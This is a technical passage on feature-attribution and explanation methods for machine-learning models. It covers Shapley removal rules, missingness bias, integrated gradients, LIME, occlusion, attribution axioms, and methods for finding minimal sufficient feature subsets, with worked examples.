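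The conditional rule may still help an auditor look for proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and conditional values still gave the index credit because it correlates with features the model did use. The same could happen with a protected feature that a company left out of its model. But the credit shows only that the omitted feature correlates with features the model uses, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to find this out, such as checking the correlations directly.

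Conditional values are also harder to compute. Covert and Lee list several approximations, such as assuming that the features follow a normal distribution or training a second model to fill in the missing ones, but none is guaranteed to be accurate. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) says that the debate over when to use each rule is ongoing.

### Inputs unlike the training data

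The interventional rule also has a serious weakness. A second model that returns x₂ and ignores x₁ gives the same output as the first model on all the data, because the two features are always equal. Yet its interventional Shapley values are (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), while the conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for both models. The interventional values differ only because the rule runs the models on inputs such as (−1, 1), which never occur in the data.

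That is useful if the correlation between the features might not hold elsewhere, as with a timestamp and a disease in a new hospital. It is also risky. These two models are simple enough to behave sensibly on any input, but nothing in a network's training makes it do so when the features conflict. Its output on such inputs may be an accident that never affects a real prediction.

Fixed baselines have the same problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the image changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking pushed the predictions towards "healthy" even when it avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. An explainer's output would therefore show the masked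 regions as supporting the diagnosis.

Researchers call this systematic shift missingness bias. It has been a concern since at least 2021, when Hase, Xie and Bansal put "the out-of-distribution problem" in the title of a paper on feature importance. Sridhar and colleagues cite that paper for the claim that explanations often reflect the masking more than the model's reasoning, and list it among attempts to fix the problem by training models on masked inputs. They also cite work showing that a dishonest developer can exploit the problem to hide a model's use of race or gender.

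Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias as the KL divergence between how often a model predicts each class on masked inputs and how often it does so on clean ones. The divergence is zero when the proportions are identical and grows as they differ more. Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. MCal multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each. They fit the matrix and constants so that the adjusted prediction on a masked input matches the network's original prediction on the clean input. In most of the experiments, they fitted a separate correction for each level of masking.

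The MCal experiments used three medical image datasets, two sets of medical questions and three tables of patient data. The models were an image network, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a set of decision trees. On one of the tables, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to about 0.00002. The trees' built-in method for handling missing values raised it to 0.213, so a model that accepts incomplete inputs can still be biased by them. Retraining on masked inputs also worked well in some cases, with a bias of only 0.00067 on the brain scans. On those scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest came closer to preserving the prediction by themselves after MCal's correction.

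These results show that a simple correction can remove much of the shift in class proportions. They are weaker evidence that the corrected outputs are right for individual images, because a model could get the proportions right and still misclassify many scans. MCal also learns to repeat the original prediction whatever the mask covers, even when it covers the tumour. Finally, the explanation now describes the corrected model, which is not the model in use unless the hospital also adopts the correction.

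### What a baseline hides

Even without missingness bias, Shapley values computed with a fixed baseline give no credit to pixels that already match it. If the baseline is black, replacing a black pixel changes nothing, so v(S) is the same whether or not S contains that pixel, and its Shapley value is zero. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and a network might recognise a collapsed lung by the dark space around it. Any completely black pixels in that space would get no credit, however much the network relied on them. A grey baseline would cause the same problem for pixels of that shade of grey.

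Sarpong and Commey use a model that returns x₁ times x₂ to show how much attributions depend on the baseline. On the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5. A baseline of (1, 0) gives x₁ a value of 0 and x₂ a value of 1. Both attributions are correct, since the second explains only the effect of changing x₂ from 0 to 1.

The blind spot is sometimes useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a bank explaining a rejected loan could use a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then gets no credit, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. When no single baseline is an obvious choice, they suggest averaging over baselines drawn from data, which is the interventional rule.

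*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) proposes revealing features gradually instead of switching them from unknown to known in one step. It builds on integrated gradients, which moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual values and adds up each feature's effect along the way. The new method, Reveal-IG, starts with a wide spread of possible values for every pixel, gradually narrows it around the actual image, and tracks the network's average output over the spread at each stage. A pixel whose actual value equals the starting average can still get credit, because narrowing the spread may change the average output.

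Murphy and Shrestha also tested the methods on functions of two features. They moved a small bump in the function around a circle, far from the input they were explaining. The integrated gradients scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that input. Reveal-IG's scores also changed, but less. Murphy and Shrestha report that Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure in tests on 1,000 photographs with two image networks. But some of those measures remove pixels by blurring them, so the comparison also depends on a removal rule.

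Reveal-IG doesn't solve the off-distribution problem. It varies each pixel independently, so the early images are mostly random noise, unlike any photograph. The final images also keep a little noise, so the scores add up to a change in the average output on noisy images and may not match the output on the clean image.

### What to write down before a test

All these choices change the target, so a tester should record them before computing any scores. The tester should start with the removal rule and describe it in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Writing only "SHAP" isn't enough, because some versions of the software offer more than one rule. If the rule uses a baseline, the tester should give its exact values, and if it draws from data, the tester should give the dataset and the number of draws.

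The choice of which output to explain also matters. Suppose two features each add 3 to a logit that starts at 0. The probability is 0.953 with one feature and 0.998 with both. If a subset is sufficient when it brings the output within 0.05 of its full value, one feature is sufficient for the probability. We need both for the logit, because one feature only brings it to 3 out of 6.

Finally, the tester has to decide what counts as one feature. If we treat x₁ and x₂ in the duplicate example as a single feature, the interventional and conditional rules agree and give it a score of 1, but we can no longer tell whether the model uses x₁ or x₂. In an image, removing one pixel of a timestamp may have no effect because the remaining pixels still identify the hospital, so it makes more sense to remove a patch that covers the whole timestamp.

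For the X-ray network, the record might read: "Shapley values for the cancer logit, with the image divided into 196 square patches and removed patches replaced with those at the same positions in 100 training X-rays drawn at random from both hospitals."

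## Working out what each attribution score estimates

Once the removal rule is fixed, an explainer still has to turn the model's outputs or gradients into one score per feature. In the formulas below, f is the model, x the input, b the baseline and N the full set of d features. As before, v(S) is the output when only the s features in S are known.

| Method | Score of feature i | In words |
|---|---|---|
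| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | Change in output per unit of feature i, for a tiny change |
| Gradient × input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | Drop in output if feature i fell to zero and the slope never changed |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα | Feature i's share of the change as all features move together from b to x |
| Occlusion | v(N) − v(N without i) | Drop in output when only feature i is missing |
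| Shapley value | Σ s!(d − s − 1)!/d! · [v(S with i) − v(S)], over all S without i | Average effect of adding feature i, over all orders |
| LIME | wᵢ in the sum w₀ + Σ wⱼzⱼ that minimises Σ π(z) · [f(x_z) − w₀ − Σ wⱼzⱼ]² plus a penalty | Weight of feature i in the best simple sum, fitted to versions of x with features removed |

In the LIME formula, z is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which features to keep. x_z is the input after masking, and π(z) is the weight of that mask in the fit.

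Two small functions are enough to distinguish most of these methods: min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, and max(x₁, x₂), which returns the larger. For both functions, the baseline is (0, 0) and the output rises from 0 to 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, uses min to compare that method with Shapley values.

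| Method | min at (1, 3) | max at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | undefined |
| Gradient × input | (1, 0) | undefined |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | depends on how the software handles ties |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME, all masks weighted equally | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

### Slopes and paths

At (1, 3), a small increase in x₁ raises the minimum by the same amount, while a small change in x₂ doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore (1, 0). It identifies x₁ as the feature that limits the output, but it doesn't show that x₂ would determine the output if x₂ fell below 1.

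The gradient also misses any feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues' example is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although removing the feature by setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* that the gradient's sign can also mislead. For example, 3x − x² is 2 at x = 2, so the feature adds 2 relative to a baseline of 0, but the slope at x = 2 is −1.

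Gradients depend on units too. If we record a length in centimetres instead of metres, its gradient shrinks by a factor of 100. Multiplying by the input cancels this out, but the score then depends on where the scale's zero is, so a temperature gets different scores in Celsius and Fahrenheit. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, so changing the amount of noise changes what the score estimates. If the software averages absolute values instead, the result is not the gradient of any blurred model.

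Integrated gradients add up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the levelled-off example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. For min, the points on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3) have the form (α, 3α), so x₁ is the smaller number everywhere except at the start and gets all the credit.

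A different path would give a different answer. If we raise x₁ to 1 first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0. Raising x₂ then brings the output to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. If we raise x₂ first, x₁ gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages over these two paths, so it gives each feature 0.5. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, uses this example when it calls the choice between the two methods subjective.

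For max at (1, 1), the straight line runs entirely through ties between x₁ and x₂, where max has no gradient, but software still returns scores. Software commonly sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. With that convention, writing max as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives scores of (0, 1), and writing it as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives (1, 0). A rule that splits ties evenly would give (0.5, 0.5). Exact ties are rare with continuous measurements, but they are easy to create in a small test model, and a tester could mistake the resulting scores for a fault in the explainer.

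### Removals and local fits

Occlusion removes one feature from the full input and scores it by the drop in output. Removing either x₁ or x₂ lowers min from 1 to 0, so each feature gets 1 and the scores sum to twice the output. Removing either one leaves max at 1, so both get 0, even though removing both would lower the output to 0. A zero from occlusion therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. In an image, removing patches in pairs would reveal some patches that can substitute for each other, but 196 patches make 19,110 pairs.

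The occlusion score is the term in the Shapley average where the feature is added last. Sarpong and Commey describe it as an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value when the removed features are independent of the rest. If they mean independence in the data, max is a counterexample, because its occlusion and Shapley scores differ and neither calculation uses any facts about the data. The two scores are sure to agree only if the features don't interact in the model.

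Under max, a feature adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), the same as for min. As with the film program, Shapley values don't show whether the model needs both features or just one. Occlusion does distinguish these two cases, so it is worth computing both scores.

An exact Shapley value requires v for all 2ᵈ subsets. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear function to the masked outputs. In this fit, a mask that keeps s features has weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. The fit must also reproduce the output exactly when all features are present and when none are. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the fit uses every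 mask, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

LIME is the same kind of fit, but the user can choose other mask weights. Masks that move the input further from the original usually get less weight, and a setting called the kernel width controls how quickly the weight falls. If each removed feature multiplies the weight by t and the fit has no penalty term, fitting the four masked versions of min gives each feature a score of 1/(1 + t). For max, the score is t/(1 + t). With t = 1, both scores are 0.5. With t = 0.1, the score is 0.91 for min and 0.09 for max. As t approaches zero, the fit depends almost entirely on the full input and the single removals, so LIME's scores approach the occlusion scores.

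With more than two features, weighting all masks equally gives Banzhaf values, which give every subset the same weight, rather than Shapley values. For the second film review, these are 0.125 for "very", 0.425 for "good" and 0.375 for "nice", which sum to 0.925 although the output is 0.9. LIME also can't represent interactions, because it fits a simple sum. For example, the equal-weight fit to min has w₀ = −0.25 and predicts 0.75 for the full input, where the true output is 1. LIME's scores depend on the kernel width, on what replaces removed features, and on the penalty, which keeps the sum simple by shrinking weights or setting them to zero.

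### Scores that a procedure defines

Class activation maps and layer-wise relevance scores have no target defined separately from the procedures that compute them. Grad-CAM, the best-known class activation method, starts from the output of a late layer in an image network, a set of small grids that show where certain patterns appear. It multiplies each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds up the grids, replaces negative values with zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. Choosing a different layer therefore changes the target. Averaging the gradient also discards information. If the gradient is +1 in one half of a grid and −1 in the other, the grid gets a weight of zero, even though both halves affect the class score. The variant HiResCAM skips the averaging for this reason.

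Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network. In the basic rule, each unit shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much they contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Other rules favour positive contributions, which can give credit to a feature that doesn't affect the output. For example, suppose a network computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂ and returns h₁ − h₂, which equals x₁. On the input (1, 1), the proportional rule gives (1, 0). A rule that follows only positive contributions sends all the relevance through h₁ and gives (0.5, 0.5). A network that returned x₁ directly would get (1, 0) under both rules.

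This makes relevance scores hard to test against what the model's output depends on, because the scores also depend on how the network computes that output. The target is simpler when every layer of a ReLU network without constant terms uses a slightly stabilised version of the proportional rule. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that the rule then reduces to gradient × input.

### What the axioms settle

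The main formal argument for Shapley values and integrated gradients is that they satisfy certain axioms. One axiom they share is completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the change in output, f(x) − f(b) with a fixed baseline b. Integrated gradients satisfy it because integrating the slopes along a path from b to x gives the total change. Shapley values satisfy it because every order of adding features starts with none and ends with all. Occlusion violates it in both examples, with sums of 2 and 0 instead of 1. But completeness is a weak requirement, since a method that always gave the whole change to the first feature in the table, whatever the model did, would also satisfy it.

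Shapley's 1953 theorem adds three conditions:

- Symmetry: two features with the same effect on every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Only the Shapley values satisfy both these conditions and completeness. The proof splits v into a sum of simple parts, each of which is nonzero only when all the features in a particular group are present. For each part, features outside the group get 0 by the dummy condition, and features inside it get equal shares by symmetry and completeness. In our example, min is one such part, so each feature gets 0.5. We can write max(x₁, x₂) as x₁ + x₂ − min(x₁, x₂), so by linearity x₁ gets 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

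Sundararajan and colleagues emphasise two other axioms. Sensitivity requires that a feature get a nonzero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The plain gradient fails this in the levelled-off example. Implementation invariance requires that networks computing the same function get the same scores, which rules out methods like the positive-only relevance rule. They also claim that integrated gradients are the only single-path method that preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It replaces those claims with four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfy within a stated class of methods.

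Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy a symmetry axiom, but they disagree about min, a function that treats its two inputs alike, because their axioms differ. For Shapley values, symmetry applies to v, and neither feature adds anything without the other, so they must get equal scores. For integrated gradients, symmetry applies only when the two features equal each other in both the input and the baseline. Here the input values are 1 and 3, so the axiom allows unequal scores.

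The axioms therefore don't determine the method, the baseline, the removal rule or the output to explain. They also don't guarantee that the scores answer the user's question. An engineer who wants to raise min(x₁, x₂) should use the scores (1, 0), since only x₁ is limiting it. Someone who wants to know which features are necessary for the output should use (1, 1). Neither would learn much from an equal split. Sarpong and Commey also cite an impossibility result, which states that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties.

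### A different target or a poor estimate

Occlusion's scores of (0, 0) for max are exact, so more computation won't change them. A user who wanted to know whether the model depends on these features at all needs a score that estimates a different quantity. Other bad scores come from too little computation, and it takes some care to tell whether a bad score has that cause or comes from estimating the wrong quantity.

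Estimation error in integrated gradients usually comes from taking too few steps along the path. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but is almost flat near x = 1. If we evaluate the slope at the end of each step, one step gives 0.034, 20 steps give 0.874 and 300 steps give 0.985. Sundararajan and colleagues consider 20 to 300 gradient calls enough in practice. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in output, so a gap between the two shows that the estimate is off, but with many features, errors in opposite directions can cancel out and hide the problem.

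Checking completeness does not detect errors in sampled Shapley values. A common sampling method draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's effect across them. For min, a single order gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both sum to 1, but every score is off by 0.5. With 100 random orders, the typical error falls to 0.05. KernelSHAP has the same problem, since its fit forces the scores to sum correctly however few masks it uses. Good estimates for images also require many calls to the network. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, so a single order takes about 10,000 calls.

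LIME's kernel width affects both what the score estimates and how noisy the estimate is. In the min example, the score with unlimited samples is 1/(1 + t), so changing the width changes the target. If a user wants the effect of small removals, a wide kernel estimates the wrong quantity, but a narrow kernel makes the estimate noisier because few random masks stay close to the input. With 20 features, each kept or removed by a coin flip, a mask that removes at most one feature comes up about once in 50,000 draws, so a run with 5,000 samples will probably contain none.

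Computing the target exactly on a model with few features separates estimation error from a wrong choice of target. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets to enumerate, but 20 have more than a million. The tester computes the exact Shapley values under the chosen removal rule, then runs the explainer under the same rule with increasing numbers of samples and different random seeds. The distance between the explainer's scores and the exact scores is estimation error. If the exact scores don't measure what the tester wants to know, the target is wrong. For integrated gradients, the tester can solve the integral by hand or approximate it with several thousand steps.

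An explainer that passes a test with ten features may still estimate badly with 196 image patches. Nobody can compute the exact answer at that size, so Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing the scores with those from a run that uses more samples or steps, and reporting the number used, the seeds and the variance. Agreement between runs shows that the scores are stable, but both runs could share the same bias.

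### Additive models as a larger test

Additive models let us check explainers on inputs with many features. The output of an additive model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, so we can read each feature's contribution directly from the model. If the functions are smooth and the methods use the same fixed baseline, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all estimate the same quantity for each feature, which is the change in its function between the baseline and the input.

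Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used this idea in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* They generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. They also trained additive models on three tables of data (house prices, reoffending and home credit) and on small images of handwritten digits. Some parts of these models used two or more features together. For each such part, the test compared the sum of the explainer's scores for those features with the part's true contribution, so it couldn't detect whether the explainer had divided credit wrongly among them.

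The error measure was cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. On the trained models, SHAP's average error ranged from 0.000 to 0.049 and was highest on the digits. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the home credit data, LIME's error was 0.193 for a neural network and 0.949 for a model made of smooth curves. On the random formulas, every explainer's error grew with the number of features and the amount of interaction.

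Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a "nuanced" no. For SHAP, though, exact interventional Shapley values would have had no error on the random formulas. By linearity we can treat each part of a formula separately, features that a part doesn't use get zero from it, and completeness makes the remaining scores sum to that part's output minus its average. SHAP's errors there must therefore come from estimation, such as sampling a tiny fraction of the subsets or summarising the data in a few representative rows. These errors are a problem for anyone using SHAP's default settings on a large model, but they aren't evidence against Shapley values as a target.

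Part of LIME's error in this test comes from how its contributions were calculated. LIME fitted slopes to the feature values themselves instead of to masks, and the researchers multiplied each slope by the feature's value to get a contribution. If part of a model is x² and x is 2, a fit very close to the input has a slope of about 4, which gives a contribution of about 8, while the true contribution is 4. More samples won't close that gap. A different kernel width might have reduced LIME's errors, but the test used default settings for every explainer.

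Shapley values with the conditional removal rule did worse than ordinary SHAP on every trained model where Carmichael and Scheirer ran both, with errors of 0.111 to 0.209. We should expect this when features are correlated, because the conditional rule gives credit to features that the model doesn't use, though they found it surprising. The random formulas had independent features, so both rules had the same target, but the conditional version still did worse. That suggests poor estimation, or a different mix of formulas, since the conditional version explained only 40% of them.

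The comparison between SHAP and LIME on the formulas needs the same caution. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of them and LIME for only 39%, so their average scores cover different sets of formulas. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew because the harder formulas, on which it failed, were left out of its average. The scoring may also have favoured SHAP. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, so the researchers added the true average of each contribution back in. If two features contribute 10 each on average, and their true contributions are 11 and 9, an explainer that gets both differences backwards ends up with 9 and 11, which is a cosine distance of only 0.02 from the true contributions.

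An explainer's scores can add up to the model's output even when the individual scores are inaccurate, so checking completeness isn't enough. For each of the seven trained models, Carmichael and Scheirer ranked the explainers by how well their scores added up to the model's output and by how accurate the individual scores were. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.2 to 1.

### Where the definitions stand now

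Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey describes an attribution by up to five choices: the value function v, the baseline or reference data, the path, the distribution of masks, and the rule for passing relevance back through a network. Shapley values, for example, need a value function but no single path, while integrated gradients need a baseline and a path. Stating the relevant choices, along with the output and the features, fully defines what the attribution estimates. The survey also proposes a ten-item reporting checklist, which it does not present as an agreed standard.

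Definitions of the output and the features are less settled for language models that generate text. The output could be the score of the next word, the probability of a whole answer or whether the answer is correct, and the features could be word fragments, sentences or entire documents. Sarpong and Commey list attribution for these models as an open problem.

They recommend that when two explainers disagree, a researcher first check that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The researcher should then compare the value functions and baselines, measure each method's estimation error, and report a real disagreement only if all of these match. Disagreement between methods that make different choices can still reveal something about the model, although they argue that it reflects only those choices. With the same fixed baseline, integrated gradients, Shapley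 values and occlusion all agree on a smooth additive model. For min, exact computation gives (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) respectively, and this disagreement shows that the features interact, which none of the three sets of scores would show by itself.

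## Finding and checking minimal sufficient subsets

Attribution methods differ in what their scores estimate. Subset methods differ in what they count as enough for a prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, sort them by what happens to the features outside the subset, which gives three definitions:

- Baseline: the prediction stays the same when every other feature takes a fixed baseline value.
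- Probabilistic: the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability when the other features take random values.
- Provable: the prediction stays the same for every combination of values that the other features can take in a stated domain.

A minimal subset of the third kind is also known as an abductive explanation or, in Darwiche and Hirth's term, a sufficient reason.

### One formula, three definitions

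Consider a model that returns 1 if x₁ is 1, or if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and otherwise returns 0. It returns 1 on the input (1, 1, 1). The table shows what happens when we keep some of these features and replace each of the others, first with 0 and then with a fair coin flip between 0 and 1.

| Features kept | Output with the rest at 0 | Probability of 1 with the rest random | Is 1 guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
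| none | 0 | 0.625 | no |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.75 | no |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.75 | no |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| all | 1 | 1 | yes |

Under the provable definition, the minimal sufficient subsets are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. Keeping only x₂ isn't enough, because the output is 0 when x₁ and x₃ are both 0. That is one of four equally likely combinations of x₁ and x₃, so {x₂} preserves the prediction with probability 0.75. If we require a probability of at least 0.7, the minimal subsets are {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₃}. If we require only 0.6, the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation contains no features.

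With zeros as the baseline, the baseline definition gives the same two subsets as the provable definition. With the baseline (0, 1, 0), x₃ is sufficient by itself because x₂ is already 1. A user who saw only {x₃} wouldn't learn that x₃ has no effect without x₂.

The provable definition is guaranteed to be the strictest only if its domain includes the baseline and the random values. For images, researchers often restrict the domain to small changes in each pixel. Bassan and colleagues (2025) tested subsets on handwritten digits by letting the pixels outside each subset change by at most 0.12 and searching for the most damaging changes. Under these changes, about 98% of the subsets from SIS, a method that removes features one at a time, preserved the prediction. When zeros replaced the other pixels, only 46% did. For Anchors, another subset method, the figures were 98% and 16%. A claim that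 a subset is "robustly sufficient" therefore means little unless the size of the domain is given.

### Minimal or smallest

A sufficient subset is subset-minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient subset has fewer features. In the example, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both subset-minimal, but only {x₁} is smallest.

The simplest search is greedy deletion. It starts with all the features and tries to drop each one in turn. If the remaining features are still sufficient, the feature stays out; otherwise it goes back in. In our formula, trying x₁ first leaves {x₂, x₃}, neither of which can be dropped. Trying x₃ and then x₂ leaves {x₁}. The order in which the search tries the features therefore determines whether it finds the smallest subset.

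Under the provable definition, one pass of greedy deletion always ends with a subset-minimal set. Adding a feature to a sufficient subset can't make it insufficient, because fixing one more feature only narrows the range of inputs on which the prediction must stay the same. So if we can't drop a feature from a set, we can't drop it later from a smaller set, and we don't need to try it again.

The baseline definition gives no such guarantee. Suppose a model returns 1 if x₁ is 1 and x₂ equals x₃, and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. {x₁} is sufficient, because x₂ and x₃ are equal when both are 0. {x₁, x₂} is not, because x₂ is now 1 while x₃ is still 0, but the full set is sufficient again. Greedy deletion starts with all three features and returns all three, even after further passes, because dropping any one changes the output to 0. Similarly, in the earlier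 beer review, "amazing" and "appearance" are enough for a score of 1 until we add "bad taste".

### Searching by running the model

The main subset methods serve different definitions and require different choices from the user.

| Method | Meaning of "enough" | Subsets returned | Set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | Baseline | One or more, with no features in common | Score threshold and baseline |
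| Anchors | Probabilistic | One | Required probability and source of random values |
| L2X | Probabilistic, as judged by a second network | One | Number of features |
| INVASE | Probabilistic, as judged by a second network | One | Penalty for each feature |
| Greedy deletion with a verifier | Provable | One per run | Domain and order of features |

SIS stands for sufficient input subsets. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *What made you do this?*, begin with a threshold for the model's score, such as 0.85 for a positive review. The method then works as follows:

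1. Start with all the features, and remove the one whose removal leaves the score highest. Repeat until none are left, and record the order.
2. Put the features back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches the threshold. These features are the first subset.
3. Remove that subset for good and search the remaining features for another. Stop when the remaining features together no longer reach the threshold.

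Carter and colleagues replace a removed feature with its average value in the data. They considered drawing random values instead, but this changed predictions by roughly the same amount and took more computation. Replacing features with zeros changed predictions more than using averages did, so the researchers thought zeros carried unwanted information.

The first step of SIS continues even after the score has fallen below the threshold, because the score may recover. In the model that checks whether x₂ equals x₃, removing x₃ lowers the output to 0, and removing x₂ next brings it back to 1. This leaves x₁ to be removed last, so the second step finds {x₁}, which greedy deletion missed. But all three first removals give 0, so this result depends on how the software breaks the tie. If the software removes x₁ first, the output never recovers and SIS returns all three features.

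Both results are consistent with Carter and colleagues' proof that removing any single feature from a returned subset brings the score below the threshold. The proof doesn't guarantee that removing two features at once would also bring it below the threshold. SIS therefore returns a set that is minimal with respect to single removals, and under the baseline definition this set can be much larger than a truly minimal one.

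On "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)", SIS returns both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, but it can't return subsets that overlap. Greg, the college applicant, had two sufficient reasons, and both included his exam result. SIS would return only one of them, because removing it also removes the exam result, and the remaining features aren't enough to admit him. Carter and colleagues chose non-overlapping subsets to keep the computation manageable and the list short, and their method guarantees that the prediction changes once all the returned subsets are removed. If the average input already reaches the threshold, SIS returns nothing, because no feature of this input was needed.

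Finding one subset among 196 image patches takes 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 runs of the model, although a computer can do many of them in parallel.

Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) builds a subset up instead of cutting the input down. It starts with no features and tries adding each one. For each candidate subset, it fills in the other features at random many times and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It uses most of its samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart, keeps the best few, and extends them until one preserves the prediction with the required probability, typically 95%. If several do, it chooses the one that applies to the largest share of inputs. On our formula, the probability is 0.625 with no features fixed and rises to 1 when x₁ is added, so the search stops there and never reports {x₂, x₃}.

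Because the probability is estimated from samples, a subset that appears to reach 95% may fall slightly short. Even when the estimate is correct, a 95% threshold allows exceptions. Marques-Silva (2026), in the talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, objects that Anchors can produce incorrect explanations. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the result as a rule without exceptions, which the threshold doesn't guarantee. The result also depends on where the random values come from. For text, Anchors can replace missing words with similar ones, which is a different test from replacing them with blanks.

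### Training a network to choose

L2X and INVASE learn to select features from many examples, so they don't need a new search for each input. L2X trains two networks together. The first picks k features from an input, where the user chooses k. The second predicts the explained model's output from those features alone, with the others blanked out. Training adjusts both networks to make this prediction as accurate as possible, using a smooth approximation to the selection step so that gradients can pass through it. In effect, L2X looks for the k features that carry the most information about the output.

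A fixed k can't suit every input. The film program needs one word for the first review and two for the second. With k = 1, L2X can't return {"very", "good"}, and with k = 2 it has to add an unnecessary word to {"nice"}.

INVASE lets the number of kept features vary. Its selector gives each feature a probability of being kept. A second network predicts from the kept features and a third from the whole input. Training rewards the selector for keeping the second network nearly as accurate as the third, with a penalty for each feature kept. A higher penalty gives smaller subsets. To explain a model, these networks must train on the model's outputs. If they train on the correct labels instead, the selector finds features relevant to the labels, which the model may not use.

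Neither method checks its subset by running the explained model on it. The second network might get the right answer from features that the explained model ignores but that correlate with the ones it uses. The choice of features can also reveal the answer. If the selector keeps the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, the second network can infer the prediction from the word's position alone. A user can catch both problems by keeping the selected features, replacing the rest under a stated removal rule, and running the explained model on the result.

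### Proving that a subset is enough

Proving that a subset is sufficient requires a verifier, because no number of random trials can do it. A verifier is a program that analyses a network mathematically and either proves that every input in a given range gets the same prediction or finds one that doesn't. Greedy deletion then works as before, with one call to the verifier for each feature.

A run returns one minimal sufficient subset, but an auditor may need all of them. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes how to get them from counterfactuals. In "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)", the minimal sets of features that we could change to get an output of 0 are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. A sufficient subset must contain at least one feature from each of these sets, or we could still change the output. The minimal subsets that do so, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, are exactly the provable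 ones. We can also derive the minimal sets of changes from the minimal sufficient subsets in the same way, so a search can build both lists together.

Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that finding a smallest subset for a ReLU network is NP-complete under the baseline definition, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking one subset under that definition takes a single run of the network, but n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Computer scientists believe the problem is harder still under the other two definitions (Σ₂ᴾ-complete for the provable definition and NPᴾᴾ-hard for the probabilistic one). Under the provable definition, even checking one subset is hard.

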